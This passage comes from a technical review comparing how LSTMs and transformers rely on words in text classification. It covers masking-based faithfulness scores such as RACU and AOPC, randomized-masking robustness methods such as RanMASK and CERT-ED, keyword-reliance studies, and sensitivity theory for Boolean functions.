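The random-masking curve for each model runs from its score on complete text to its score with everything masked. Madsen and colleagues plot the points in between but don't list their values. On IMDB and SST, both models end at 33%, which is the F1 score for giving the same answer to every text when the two classes are equally common. On SNLI, the researchers mask only one sentence of each pair, and the models still score 67% or 71% using the other. Masking can therefore lower the LSTM's score on SNLI by at most about 11 points.

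To summarise each curve in one number, they use the relative area between curves (RACU), the ratio described earlier for RoBERTa classifiers trained with masks. Let rᵢ be the share of tokens masked at step i, bᵢ the score after random masking, pᵢ the score after masking the top-ranked tokens, and b_I the score with everything masked. Then

RACU = Σ ½(rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ)[(bᵢ − pᵢ) + (bᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁)] / Σ ½(rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ)[(bᵢ − b_I) + (bᵢ₊₁ − b_I)].

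Suppose a classifier scores 90, 80 and 50 when none, half and all of its input tokens are masked at random, and 90, 60 and 50 when they are masked in ranked order. The area between the two curves is 10, and the area between the random curve and the fully masked score of 50 is 25, so RACU is 10/25, or 40%. A ranking worse than random gives a negative RACU.

The attribution methods were attention weights (for the LSTM only), gradient size, input times gradient, and integrated gradients (IG). The table gives RACU in percent.

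| Dataset | LSTM, attention | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, input × gradient | LSTM, IG | RoBERTa, gradient | RoBERTa, input × gradient | RoBERTa, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
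| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

The results support the earlier point that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. Integrated gradients was the best method for RoBERTa on SNLI but did worse than random for the LSTM. On IMDB, gradient size scored 25.4% for RoBERTa and only 3.1% for the LSTM. For RoBERTa, integrated gradients was also the best method on both sentiment datasets but the worst on all three bAbI tasks.

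The best word rankings for the LSTM and RoBERTa performed similarly on sentiment. With integrated gradients, RACU was 32.5% for the LSTM and 35.1% for RoBERTa on IMDB, and 37.8% and 32.9% on SST. If RoBERTa's usable cues were spread over many more words than the LSTM's, we would expect RoBERTa to score well below the LSTM on both datasets. The similar scores are only weak evidence against such a difference, because a better ranking could raise either model's score.

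When the researchers instead masked ten tokens one at a time on IMDB, the LSTM's score fell significantly lower than RoBERTa's, a difference in the same direction as Yang and colleagues' result. But the researchers had retrained both networks at every step, so RoBERTa may simply have been better at learning from the remaining tokens because of its pretraining.

The hospital records are a poor basis for comparing the architectures. RoBERTa's input is limited to 512 tokens, while the LSTM's records average over 2,200, so masking 10% of the tokens removes about 51 for RoBERTa and 220 for the LSTM. The records do illustrate redundancy well, because a long record can mention the same condition many times and a single ranking misses some of the repetitions. On Diabetes, gradient size and input times gradient beat the random baseline only with Recursive ROAR, for both models.

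Retraining also introduces a problem called class leakage. Madsen and colleagues rank words by their importance to the correct class. If a method ranks *bad* highly in negative reviews but not in positive ones, masking removes *bad* only from the negative reviews. The retrained classifier can then learn that a visible *bad* means "positive". This may be why RoBERTa's score on bAbI-3 rose slightly at 60% masking. According to Madsen and colleagues, leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more.

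### How concentrated the scores are

Madsen and colleagues also measured sparsity, which is how much of the total importance falls on the highest-scoring tokens. In their overview, they report that attention weights are the most concentrated, as mentioned earlier. In their detailed analysis, this holds only for some datasets, mainly bAbI, and integrated gradients is the sparsest in nearly all other cases. They suspect the differences are too small to matter in practice.

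Sparsity varies with the method, so comparing attention in an LSTM with integrated gradients in RoBERTa would not show whether a difference in sparsity came from the method or the model.

### Voting over heavily masked texts

Classifiers trained on heavily masked text can still be accurate. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, developed RanMASK to protect classifiers against altered words. They train RoBERTa on texts with a fixed share of the words masked at random. To classify a new text, they make many randomly masked copies, classify each one and take a majority vote. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on 1,000 unaltered test texts from each dataset.

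| Words masked (%) | AG News (%) | SST-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | not given | 92.4 |
| 30 | not given | 92.4 |
| 40 | 96.2 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 95.7 | 89.3 |
| 60 | 95.7 | 84.3 |
| 70 | 94.5 | 83.3 |
| 80 | 92.0 | 81.4 |
| 90 | 91.1 | 49.6 |
| 95 | 85.8 | not given |

The 91.1% on AG News comes from a vote over 1,000 copies of each news item, so it doesn't show that RoBERTa needs only a tenth of the words. An average item has 43 words. Each copy contains about four of them, but each word appears in about 100 copies, so the vote draws on the whole text. A vote can also be much more accurate than the individual predictions. If the prediction for each copy independently had a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 1,000 would be right almost every time.

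Zeng and colleagues don't report the accuracy for single copies, but their robustness guarantee allows a rough estimate. The guarantee concerns an attacker who changes d words. Any copy that hides all d words looks the same before and after the attack, so its classification can't change. For a text of h words with k left visible, the share of such copies is C(h − d, k) / C(h, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Let p be the share of all copies that the classifier gets right. Zeng and colleagues assume that the classifier is right equally often whether or not a copy shows a changed word. The vote is then safe if

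p · C(h − d, k) / C(h, k) > ½.

When four of a text's 43 words are visible, a guarantee against four changed words requires p above 75%, and a guarantee against five requires p above about 84%. Zeng and colleagues report a median guarantee of five words at 90% masking. This appears to be one too high, because their published procedure returns the first number that fails the check instead of the last that passes. Their table also lists a guarantee against one changed word for the SST-2 classifier trained with 20% masking, although that word would be visible in 80% of the copies. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of four for RanMASK on AG News at 90% masking.

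If the median is four, the classifier was right on roughly 75% to 84% of the single copies of a typical news item, so four random words were often enough to identify one of four topics, though less reliably than the 91.1% implies. A typical SST-2 sentence also has about four visible words at 80% masking, but the vote was right only 81.4% of the time, so sentiment seems to depend on fewer words.

The IMDB figures come from Huang and colleagues, who also used votes over 1,000 copies. They compared RanMASK with their own method, CERT-ED, which deletes words instead of masking them. Ordinary RoBERTa, which classified each complete review once, was 93.47% accurate.

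| Words removed (%) | Accuracy with masking, vote (%) | Accuracy with deletion, vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 86.87 | 88.26 |
| 95 | 50.00 | 85.58 |

Reviews in this test averaged 231 words, so masking or deleting 95% of them leaves about 12 visible. With deletion, accuracy was still 85.58%, so the remaining words held useful information even though accuracy with masking fell to 50%. The test set had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so a score of exactly 50% suggests that the masked version gave every review the same answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that too many mask tokens may confuse the model.

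The same failure may explain the 49.6% on SST-2. Zeng and colleagues could not train a classifier on that dataset at 90% masking. They point out that a high masking rate usually hides all the sentiment words in a sentence. If *love* is the only positive word, for example, most masked copies lack it once the rate passes 50%. This plausibly explains the failure on short sentences, which have only about two visible words at 90% masking, but it can't explain why deletion worked so much better on IMDB.

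Voting also makes the word-replacement counts discussed earlier harder to interpret. When Zeng and colleagues attacked the AG News classifiers with Jin and colleagues' substitution method, ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy was 15.8%. The classifier trained with 90% masking scored 55.1% with voting and 42.7% with averaged raw scores. The attack searches for small changes in the output, which voting can hide. A classifier can therefore seem to need more replacements because the search is harder, even if it uses no more cues.

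In *MaskPure*, Gietz and Kalita (2024) kept an ordinary BERT classifier and used a second BERT to fill the gaps in each masked copy before the vote. On AG News, the vote was still 93.1% accurate with 70% of the words masked and refilled, compared with 95.9% for BERT on complete texts. Their tests against attacks used only 11 copies with 30% of the words masked. Even then, the chance that a given word is masked in every copy is about two in a million. *RobustMask* (2025) applied random masking and voting to models that rank texts.

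These results show that many news items and reviews contain far more evidence than a classifier needs. They can't be used to compare transformers with recurrent networks, because none of the measurements involves an LSTM.

### Signs of reliance on keywords

An ordinary classifier does not have to use all this evidence to label a text. Training can lead it to rely on whichever cues reduce its errors most easily, and two studies suggest that these are often keywords or short phrases.

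Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2018), in *Investigating the Working of Text Classifiers*, tested what happens when the key phrases in the test texts are new. They used two sets of film reviews and a large set of scientific abstracts, and divided each as follows:

1. Train a simple word-counting classifier on all the texts and select the phrases of one to five words that most strongly indicate each class.
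2. For each class, link every selected phrase to every text that contains it. Texts that share a phrase, directly or through other texts, form a connected group.
3. Put the largest group in the training set and the other groups in the test set. If the test set is too small, select fewer phrases and try again.

A classifier might therefore be trained on reviews with *fantastic movie* and *absolutely amazing*, then be tested on reviews with *outstanding performance* and *very impressive*. Sachan and colleagues report that performance was much lower than with a random split of the same data. Their bidirectional LSTM learned the training set in one or two passes but did much worse on the test set, which they attribute to memorised keywords.

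They then tried to discourage that memorisation. One method replaces a random word in a key phrase with a placeholder, and gives the placeholder a new random vector each time. The other drops words from the training text with probability

1 − √(t / A(w)),

where t is a small constant and A(w) is the average size of the gradient for word w during training. Words with a strong influence on training therefore disappear more often. Both methods improved accuracy on the new phrases, so the LSTM could use other cues when training pushed it to.

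This is good evidence that key phrases matter, but not that the classifiers use only a few. For the film reviews, the researchers started with 1,500 phrases per class, and a classifier that combined dozens of them in every review would also perform worse without them. The division separates phrases, but most individual words occur in both the training and test sets. The texts in the two sets may also differ in other ways. In the smaller film-review dataset, for example, the training reviews averaged 290 words and the test reviews 254.

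Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *MASKER*, found a similar problem in pretrained transformers. A classifier that identifies texts about the company Apple by the word *apple* may also accept a sentence about eating one. It may then miss a sentence about the company's chief executive that doesn't contain the word. To reduce this reliance, they take the words that receive the most attention in an ordinarily fine-tuned model and treat them as keywords. They then fine-tune a model with two extra tasks:

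- With some keywords masked, the model must predict them from the remaining words.
- With some of the other words masked, the model must give every class the same probability.

In one test, Moon and colleagues trained BERT on Amazon reviews from a quarter of the 50 product categories. They measured how well its confidence separated reviews in those categories from the rest, using AUROC, a score on which 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

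| Training | AUROC (%) | Accuracy on familiar categories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.56 | 84.66 |
| Predicting randomly chosen masked words | 80.52 | 85.06 |
| Predicting masked keywords | 83.33 | 85.27 |
| Both tasks, with keywords | 85.48 | 85.15 |

Predicting keywords helped but predicting random words didn't, which suggests that BERT had relied too heavily on the keywords. The training also helped classifiers work on subjects they hadn't been trained on. When Moon and colleagues trained BERT on food reviews and tested it on film reviews, the loss of accuracy shrank from 19.2 to 10.9 points.

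The second task is harder to interpret because it directly trains the model to be uncertain when much of the text is missing. A masking test would then partly measure the effect of that training, as it would after Feng and colleagues' fine-tuning on shortened questions. Accuracy on the familiar categories barely changed, so normal test accuracy gives little indication of how strongly a classifier depends on keywords.

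MASKER improved BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT. All three had learned to predict masked words in pretraining, but after ordinary fine-tuning they still benefited from training that made them rely less on keywords.

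## Sensitivity theory and tasks with a known number of relevant inputs

On artificial tasks, researchers can decide in advance how many inputs matter, which gives them a correct count to check a masking test against. Film reviews have no such count because nobody knows how many cues a classifier should use on them. The artificial tasks are mostly Boolean functions, which take a string of yes/no values and return one yes/no answer.

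A function's sensitivity at a particular string is the number of positions where changing that one value changes the answer. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all possible strings. If s(f, x) is the sensitivity of function f at string x, and each string has n values, then

average sensitivity = (1/2ⁿ) · Σ s(f, x), summed over all 2ⁿ strings.

Three functions of nine yes-or-no inputs have different average sensitivities. The first copies one input, so only that input affects the output and the average sensitivity is 1. The second, parity, outputs "yes" if the number of yeses is even. Changing any input reverses the output, so the average sensitivity is 9. The third is a majority vote, where changing an input changes the result only when the other eight split four to four. This happens in 70 of their 256 combinations, so the average sensitivity is 9 × 70/256, or about 2.46.

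| Function | Inputs that matter | Average sensitivity | Changes needed if all nine inputs are "yes" | Inputs that settle the answer if all nine are "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying one input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 9 | 2.46 | 5 | 5 |
| Parity | 9 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

Copying one input gives the lowest average sensitivity of the three and uses the fewest inputs, so low average sensitivity doesn't imply many cues.

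Average sensitivity also differs from the number of changes needed to reverse the output on a particular string. Of the 512 possible strings, 252 split five to four, and changing any one of the five majority inputs reverses the result. In the other 260, no single change does. When all nine inputs agree, five must change to reverse the majority, whereas changing the copied input always reverses the copying function. Majority is therefore more sensitive on average but much harder to reverse on a unanimous string, which a review full of praise resembles.

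As with the word weights in the additive model, changing a value can move the total twice as far as hiding it. If all nine votes are "yes", changing five reverses the majority, but if hidden votes don't count, the answer stays "yes" until all nine are hidden. Average sensitivity is based on changing values, so it is closer to the word-replacement counts discussed earlier than to masking.

### Transformers and LSTMs on sparse functions

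Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers and LSTMs that had not been pretrained. They first tested untrained networks with random weights between −10 and 10. On strings of 20 inputs, most of the transformers computed functions of very low sensitivity, while the LSTMs' sensitivity was much higher. With the smaller starting weights usual in practice, both kinds of network had low sensitivity, though it was still somewhat lower in the transformers. The researchers also searched for random networks that computed the parity of five inputs. About one in 30,000 LSTMs did so, but they found no such network among 10 million transformers.

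They then trained both kinds of network on 1,000 strings of 40 inputs with random labels until neither made any errors. Random labels follow no rule, so a network's answers on new strings reflect its own tendencies. The transformers again had lower sensitivity.

The experiments most relevant to counting cues use sparse functions, in which only k of the inputs matter, so the average sensitivity is at most k. One task was to compute the parity of four of 40 inputs, with 30,000 training examples. The transformers learned the rule and classified new strings almost perfectly. The LSTMs got every training example right but did little better than chance on new strings. When the task was the parity of all 40 inputs, the LSTMs learned the rule easily and the transformers struggled.

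Bhattamishra and colleagues also combined the two tasks. In strings of 30 inputs, the first input determined whether the label was the parity of all the inputs or of only four. The LSTMs learned the full parity but performed at chance on the sparse one, while the transformers learned the sparse parity and performed at chance on the full one.

On sparse parity, the transformers reached perfect accuracy on clean test strings even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. Their training accuracy settled at the share of correct labels, so they had learned the rule instead of memorising the errors. The LSTMs also had trouble with easier sparse tasks once the strings were long, such as taking the majority of five inputs out of up to 200, or copying one input out of up to 700. On the longest strings their accuracy was below 75%, although they fitted the training data perfectly.

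This success suggests that transformers can learn to rely on only a few inputs when only a few matter. In the four-input task, the other 36 inputs don't affect the correct answer, so the answers of a network that is right on nearly all strings can barely depend on them. The sensitivity measurements agree. The transformers' sensitivity matched that of the target function, while the overfitted LSTMs' was much higher, so if either architecture depended on more inputs than it needed, it was the LSTM.

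However, a sparse parity task contains no redundancy, because exactly one set of inputs determines the answer. A long review usually contains many cues that would each be enough to classify it, so we can't infer from success on sparse parity how many of them a transformer would use. The transformers' advantage also mostly disappeared when Bhattamishra and colleagues inserted irrelevant symbols so that the strings varied in length, as texts do. With only 1,000 training examples, the transformers overfitted sparse parity too. The researchers don't think a general tendency towards low sensitivity explains the transformers' success on sparse functions.

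Theorists have since looked for the source of that tendency. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) shows that transformers fitting a highly sensitive function must occupy a very steep minimum, where small changes to the parameters greatly increase the error. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) replace average sensitivity with the full sensitivity profile, the number of strings at each level of sensitivity. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has some strings of low sensitivity once the inputs are long enough. Neither parity nor copying the first input has any strings with zero sensitivity, so the proof rules out both for long inputs. Majority has exponentially many such strings, and transformers learned it reliably in the paper's experiments.

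The result for copying gives only limited support to the idea that transformers spread their reliance over many inputs. It concerns a single set of parameters that must work at every length, whereas Bhattamishra and colleagues trained separate networks for each length. It also doesn't rule out dependence on one keyword. If a classifier answers "positive" whenever *great* appears, many strings have a sensitivity of zero, because no single change alters the answer for a text that contains *great* twice.

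### Choosing between repeated cues and varied ones

Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, built a task with redundant cues, which makes it more like real text. Each class had one special token and a set of 16 or 20 ordinary tokens. Every text contained special tokens of the correct class and a mixture of ordinary tokens, most of them from the correct class. A classifier could therefore label every text correctly either by finding the special token or by taking a majority vote of the ordinary ones.

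In one version, each text had three copies of the special token, and the ordinary tokens favoured the correct class by only three to two. In another, each text had one special token, and the ordinary tokens favoured the correct class by twelve to five. The table gives the share of single-token changes that would alter the answer under each rule.

| Version | Using special tokens (%) | Using ordinary tokens (%) | Rule that the model learned |
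|---|---|---|---|
| Three special tokens, vote of 3 to 2 | 0 | 28.8 | Special tokens |
| One special token, vote of 12 to 5 | 3.4 | 0 | Ordinary tokens |

To find out which rule a single-layer self-attention model had learned, the researchers replaced the special tokens in the test texts with those of the other class. Accuracy fell to zero in the first version and stayed high in the second. Both times the model had learned the rule whose output was harder to change with a single edit, even though one rule used three identical tokens and the other a broad vote.

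This is probably the best support for the keyword interpretation from sensitivity research. A long review with many opinion words resembles the second version, so a model with self-attention might learn to combine those words. But the experiment didn't include an LSTM, which might have learned the same rules, and the first version shows that the rule a model learns depends on the training texts as well as the architecture.

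In tests on real text, Vasudeva and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer with RoBERTa's architecture from scratch, giving both the same number of layers. The tasks were to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) and whether two questions have the same meaning (QQP). They then added random noise to one token's vector at a time and recorded how often the prediction changed.

| Dataset | LSTM (%) | Transformer (%) |
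|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 15 | 0.2 |
| QQP | 9 | 3 |

In a text of 50 tokens, the MRPC figures would correspond to an average sensitivity of 7.5 for the LSTM and 0.1 for the transformer. The researchers rescaled each vector so that its values had a variance of about 1, then applied noise with a variance of 15, which probably obscured most of the vector's information about the word. The LSTM was most sensitive to tokens near the end of the text, while the transformer's sensitivity was fairly even across positions, apart from the special token at the front that it uses for classification. For an LSTM that reads in one direction, the effect of masking a word may therefore depend on the word's position as well as its meaning.

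The results on images were similar. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, noise in one patch of the image changed the predictions of two vision transformers in 0.5% and 0.1% of cases, and those of two convolutional networks in 8.3% and 36.7%. All four had similar accuracy on the training images, so the transformers were not giving every image the same answer. The gap between the architectures was smaller when the researchers added noise across the whole input. A masking test that hides 15 words is closer to adding noise across the whole input than to changing one token, so the large differences for single tokens may overstate the differences that masking would show.

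The result is different for sentiment analysis, the task in most of the masking comparisons. On SST and IMDB, Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers trained from scratch did not end up with lower sensitivity than LSTMs. They replaced each word of a review in turn with random words from the vocabulary and counted the changed predictions. They also measured the shift in predicted probability and the effect of noise in a word's vector. The type of change can't fully explain the disagreement with Vasudeva and colleagues, because both groups tried noise with a variance of 15. Differences in the tasks might explain it, and so might the rescaling of the vectors, which made the noise comparably strong for both networks.

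Bhattamishra and colleagues also tested a pretrained RoBERTa on SST. It had lower sensitivity and higher accuracy than the transformers and LSTMs trained from scratch. Pretraining, or RoBERTa's larger size, therefore seems to have mattered more on this dataset than the choice between the two architectures.

### Tasks in which small changes matter

Low sensitivity is only desirable if small changes should leave the answer alone. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, measured how often they should. A language model proposes plausible replacements for some of the words in a text, and a strong classifier scores each new version from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The variance of these scores is the sensitivity of the text to that subset of words. Block sensitivity divides the text into separate subsets P₁ to P_k in whichever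 way gives the largest total:

block sensitivity = max Σ s(f, x, Pᵢ), summed over the subsets.

Changing subsets of words is useful because neighbouring words limit what can plausibly replace a single word. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the language model replaced *gorgeous* only with words such as *brilliant* and *charming*, which left the sentiment score unchanged. Changing the whole phrase could make the review negative. This text has one sensitive subset and a block sensitivity of 0.93, while "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior" has three, including *funny* and *behavior*, and a block sensitivity of 1.88. Block sensitivity counts the separate places where a change can reverse the answer. Three adjectives that support one another may count as one place, so redundancy lowers block sensitivity.

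Hahn and colleagues proved that simple classifiers have limited block sensitivity. Suppose a classifier averages features that each depend on k neighbouring words (k is 1 for a bag-of-words model), no feature vector has a norm greater than C, and the output changes at most L times as fast as the average. Its block sensitivity is then at most 2L²C²k², however long the text is.

They estimated block sensitivity on 15 tasks and compared it with the share of errors each classifier avoided relative to always giving the most common answer. The correlation was −0.71 for a bag-of-words model that averages word vectors and −0.82 for a bidirectional LSTM without pretraining, but only −0.05 for pretrained RoBERTa. Sentiment analysis had low block sensitivity, and tasks that require reasoning about the text had the highest. Within SST-2, all three classifiers did worse on the more sensitive sentences,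 but RoBERTa did better on them than the other two.

RoBERTa had supplied most of the scores for the sensitivity estimates, which might have favoured it in the comparison. To check, Hahn and colleagues asked people to label the altered texts for SST-2 and for RTE, an inference task. Sensitivity based on people's labels correlated with the original estimates at 0.85 for SST-2 and 0.91 for RTE, and RTE remained the more sensitive task.

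These results make it unlikely that pretrained transformers succeed by responding less to individual words in general. To do well on a sensitive task, a classifier must change its answer when any of several separate parts of the input changes. Masking one of those parts removes information the classifier needs, so a better classifier may be easier to disturb. This may partly explain BERT's large falls in some deletion tests on short texts.

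The figure of 0.2% for the transformer on MRPC is also open to doubt. Hahn and colleagues found that MRPC was one of the three most sensitive tasks, so a classifier that had learned it well should respond to many small changes. Their own LSTM had constant, low sensitivity on RTE because its accuracy was no better than chance. The transformer that Vasudeva and colleagues trained on MRPC may similarly have given most pairs the same answer, or its margins may have been too wide for the noise to change its predictions. The comparison on QQP is easier to trust because that task has low sensitivity.

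### Changing many inputs at once

Average sensitivity concerns one change at a time, but it does limit the effect of many random changes. If each value in a random string has a probability p of changing, then

probability that the answer changes ≤ p · average sensitivity.

*Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to explain why a transformer with low sensitivity performs well on noisy test inputs. The table shows the three functions of nine inputs under 10% noise.

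| Function | Upper limit from the bound (%) | Answer changes, average over all strings (%) | Answer changes, all nine inputs "yes" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying one input | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Majority | 24.6 | 17.6 | 0.09 |
| Parity | 90 | 43.3 | 43.3 |

A low average sensitivity therefore predicts a flat curve under random changes, even when the function depends on a single input. It doesn't predict a flat curve when someone chooses which inputs to change, since changing the one input that the copying function copies always changes its output. The theory is thus more informative about the random-masking baseline than about top-k masking. Lower average sensitivity could also explain why BERT held up better than the LSTM when Yang and colleagues masked random words, even if BERT doesn't use more keywords.

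Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, propose replacing average sensitivity with noise stability, which measures the effect of disturbing all the inputs together. For a Boolean function with answers of +1 and −1, let y be a copy of the string x in which each value has changed with probability (1 − ρ)/2. Then

noise stability = E[f(x) f(y)] = Σ ρʲ Wⱼ, summed over j from 0 to n.

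The weight Wⱼ measures how much the function depends on combinations of exactly j inputs. Noise shrinks the contribution of larger combinations more, because ρ is below 1. With 10% noise, ρ is 0.8, and stability is 0.80 for copying, 0.65 for majority and 0.13 for parity. Haris and colleagues extend the definition to the continuous vectors inside a language model by adding noise to all of them.

Noise stability matches the masking of many words better than average sensitivity does, but neither measures how many cues a model uses. A score that adds up nine votes and a score that copies one vote both have all their weight on single inputs (j = 1), so their noise stability is identical once they are scaled to the same size. A high value shows that a model depends little on large combinations of words, but the model could rely on one keyword or on fifty.

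Haris and colleagues cite a theorem by Friedgut that links low average sensitivity to fewer inputs. It states that a function with average sensitivity I agrees with some function of at most 2^(O(I/ε)) inputs on all but a fraction ε of strings. This limit grows too fast to be of much use for real models. Haris and colleagues therefore measured each token's influence directly from the size of the output's derivative, using GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma on texts of 256 tokens. Only five to ten tokens each accounted for at least a tenth of the total influence.

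They contrast this count with a theoretical limit of 1,024 tokens, which exaggerates the finding because at most ten tokens can each hold a tenth of the total influence. Still, five such tokens hold at least half of it, so the influence was highly concentrated. The first and last tokens had the most, which suggests that position explains part of the concentration. Derivatives can also miss redundant cues, and there was no LSTM for comparison. Even so, the result does not support the idea that transformers generally spread their reliance thinly over many words.

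Peters and colleagues added noise to the training data. They computed each label from the original string, changed each input with some probability, and trained the network to predict the label from the altered string. They then tested it on unaltered strings. On majority votes among three or five relevant inputs, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs. Transformers also learned a sparse parity more often than LSTMs did.

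These functions are unusual because the best way to predict the label from noisy inputs is to apply the function itself. For many other functions, a simpler rule predicts better. For example, the answer might be "yes" only if four particular inputs are all "yes", with noise flipping each input 20% of the time. Even when all four look like "yes", the chance that they were all originally "yes" is only 0.8⁴, or 41%. The best prediction is therefore always "no", which uses none of the inputs.

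Peters and colleagues tested transformers on 3,200 random functions of five to eight relevant inputs. The transformers usually came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but failed to learn the original function. The researchers then chose a function for which a much simpler rule was almost equally accurate on noisy strings. The transformers learned the simpler rule, while the LSTMs failed by memorising the training data. When the researchers changed the training objective to also reward high sensitivity, some transformers learned the original function, but only if the reward had the right strength.

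Masking words in the training text also removes evidence while keeping the label, but a mask shows where information is missing, whereas a changed value looks like any other. A classifier can therefore learn one rule for complete texts and another for masked ones, rather than learning to ignore a word like *not* because it is often hidden. This may be why masked fine-tuning didn't reduce RoBERTa's performance on complete texts. Deleting words leaves no such sign, so classifiers trained on text with random deletions may be more likely to learn a simpler rule.

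## Comparing explanation scores across architectures

Researchers often summarise a masking test as a single score and then compare the scores of different classifiers. The standard scores come from research on explanations, where researchers use them to find which attribution method best ranks the words for one classifier. A difference in score between two classifiers can have other causes, as can a difference in their flip fractions.

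### AOPC, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) averages the change in output over successive removals. Let f(x) be the classifier's output for the complete text x, usually the probability of the predicted class, and let xᵢ be the text after i removals. For a text of N words,

AOPC = (1/N) · Σ [f(x) − f(xᵢ)], summed over i from 1 to N.

Comprehensiveness is the AOPC when masking starts with the highest-ranked words. A high score means the output falls early, so the ranking put important words at the top. Sufficiency is the AOPC when masking starts with the lowest-ranked words. A low score is better here because it means the output barely changes while the top-ranked words are still visible.

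DeYoung and colleagues introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency in 2020 for a fixed set of words R. Comprehensiveness is f(x), the model's output for the full text, minus its output without R, and sufficiency is f(x) minus its output for R alone (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). Later studies average over several sizes of R. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, use 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, and they subtract sufficiency from 1 so that a higher score is better. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) swaps the two names in its wording, describing sufficiency as the effect of removing the top-ranked words. Readers therefore need to check the definitions before comparing published scores.

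### Perfect explanations with unequal scores

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) uses small examples to show why the scores mislead when compared between models. Two linear models each take four inputs that are present (1) or absent (0). The spread model has the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the concentrated model has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output 1 when all inputs are present, and each model's weights are a perfect explanation of its output.

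Removing the spread model's inputs one by one, from the largest weight down, lowers its output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The concentrated model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The concentrated model scores higher because it relies on fewer inputs, and no explanation of the spread model can score above 0.75. Even a flawed ranking that swaps the concentrated model's two most important inputs has a comprehensiveness of 0.775, which is still higher.

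Interactions between inputs also affect AOPC. Edin and colleagues' OR model outputs 0.7 if at least one of inputs 1 and 2 is present, plus 0.3 if at least one of inputs 3 and 4 is. The AND model uses the same pairs and weights but adds a pair's weight only if both inputs are present. The last column of the table gives each model's average AOPC over all possible removal orders, calculated from its formula.

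| Model | Best comprehensiveness | Best sufficiency | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, spread | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Linear, concentrated | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.625 |
| OR | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.417 |
| AND | 0.925 | 0.65 | 0.833 |

The OR and AND models depend on the same four inputs, but their best comprehensiveness scores differ more than those of the two linear models. The OR model's cues are redundant, like *great* and *liked* in the film review, so removing just one cue from a pair doesn't change the output.

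Subtracting the random baseline still leaves a gap of 0.15 between the two linear models, because random removal affects both equally. RACU, which Madsen and colleagues calculated for an LSTM and RoBERTa, would be 25% for the spread model and 55% for the concentrated one, although both have perfect explanations.

In the OR model, the better ranking also depends on the measure. Ranking inputs 1 and 2 on top gives a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.4. Ranking one input from each pair on top (2, 4, 1, 3) gives 0.425 and 0.325. The first ranking is better by comprehensiveness and the second by sufficiency, where lower is better, because removing a cue requires removing every copy of it, while one copy of each cue is enough to keep the answer. Shanklin and colleagues prove more generally that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and argue that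 the choice of measure depends on what an explanation is for. For counting cues, comprehensiveness relates to how many words must be removed, and sufficiency to how many are enough to keep the answer.

Margins affect AOPC as strongly as the number of cues does. The earlier additive classifiers with six words of weight 1 show this if a logistic function turns the total into a probability. The AOPC is 0.21 with a bias of −0.5 and 0.57 with a bias of −3.5, although the cues and weights are identical. The classifier with a bias of −0.5 is more confident but has the lower score because its probability hardly changes until most of the cues are gone.

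In long texts, comprehensiveness scores can hide a real difference in how many words models rely on. If a linear model has m cues of equal weight in a text of N words, and its output falls from 1 to 0 when all the cues are removed, its highest possible comprehensiveness is 1 − (m − 1)/(2N). In a 20-word sentence, a model with one cue scores 1 and a model with six scores 0.875. In a 200-word review, the scores are 1 and 0.988, so AOPC over a whole long review barely differs between a model that uses one cue and a model that uses six.

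### Normalising by the best and worst removal orders

Edin and colleagues' solution is to find the highest and lowest AOPC that any removal order could give for the same model and text. They then calculate where the attribution method's score lies between these limits:
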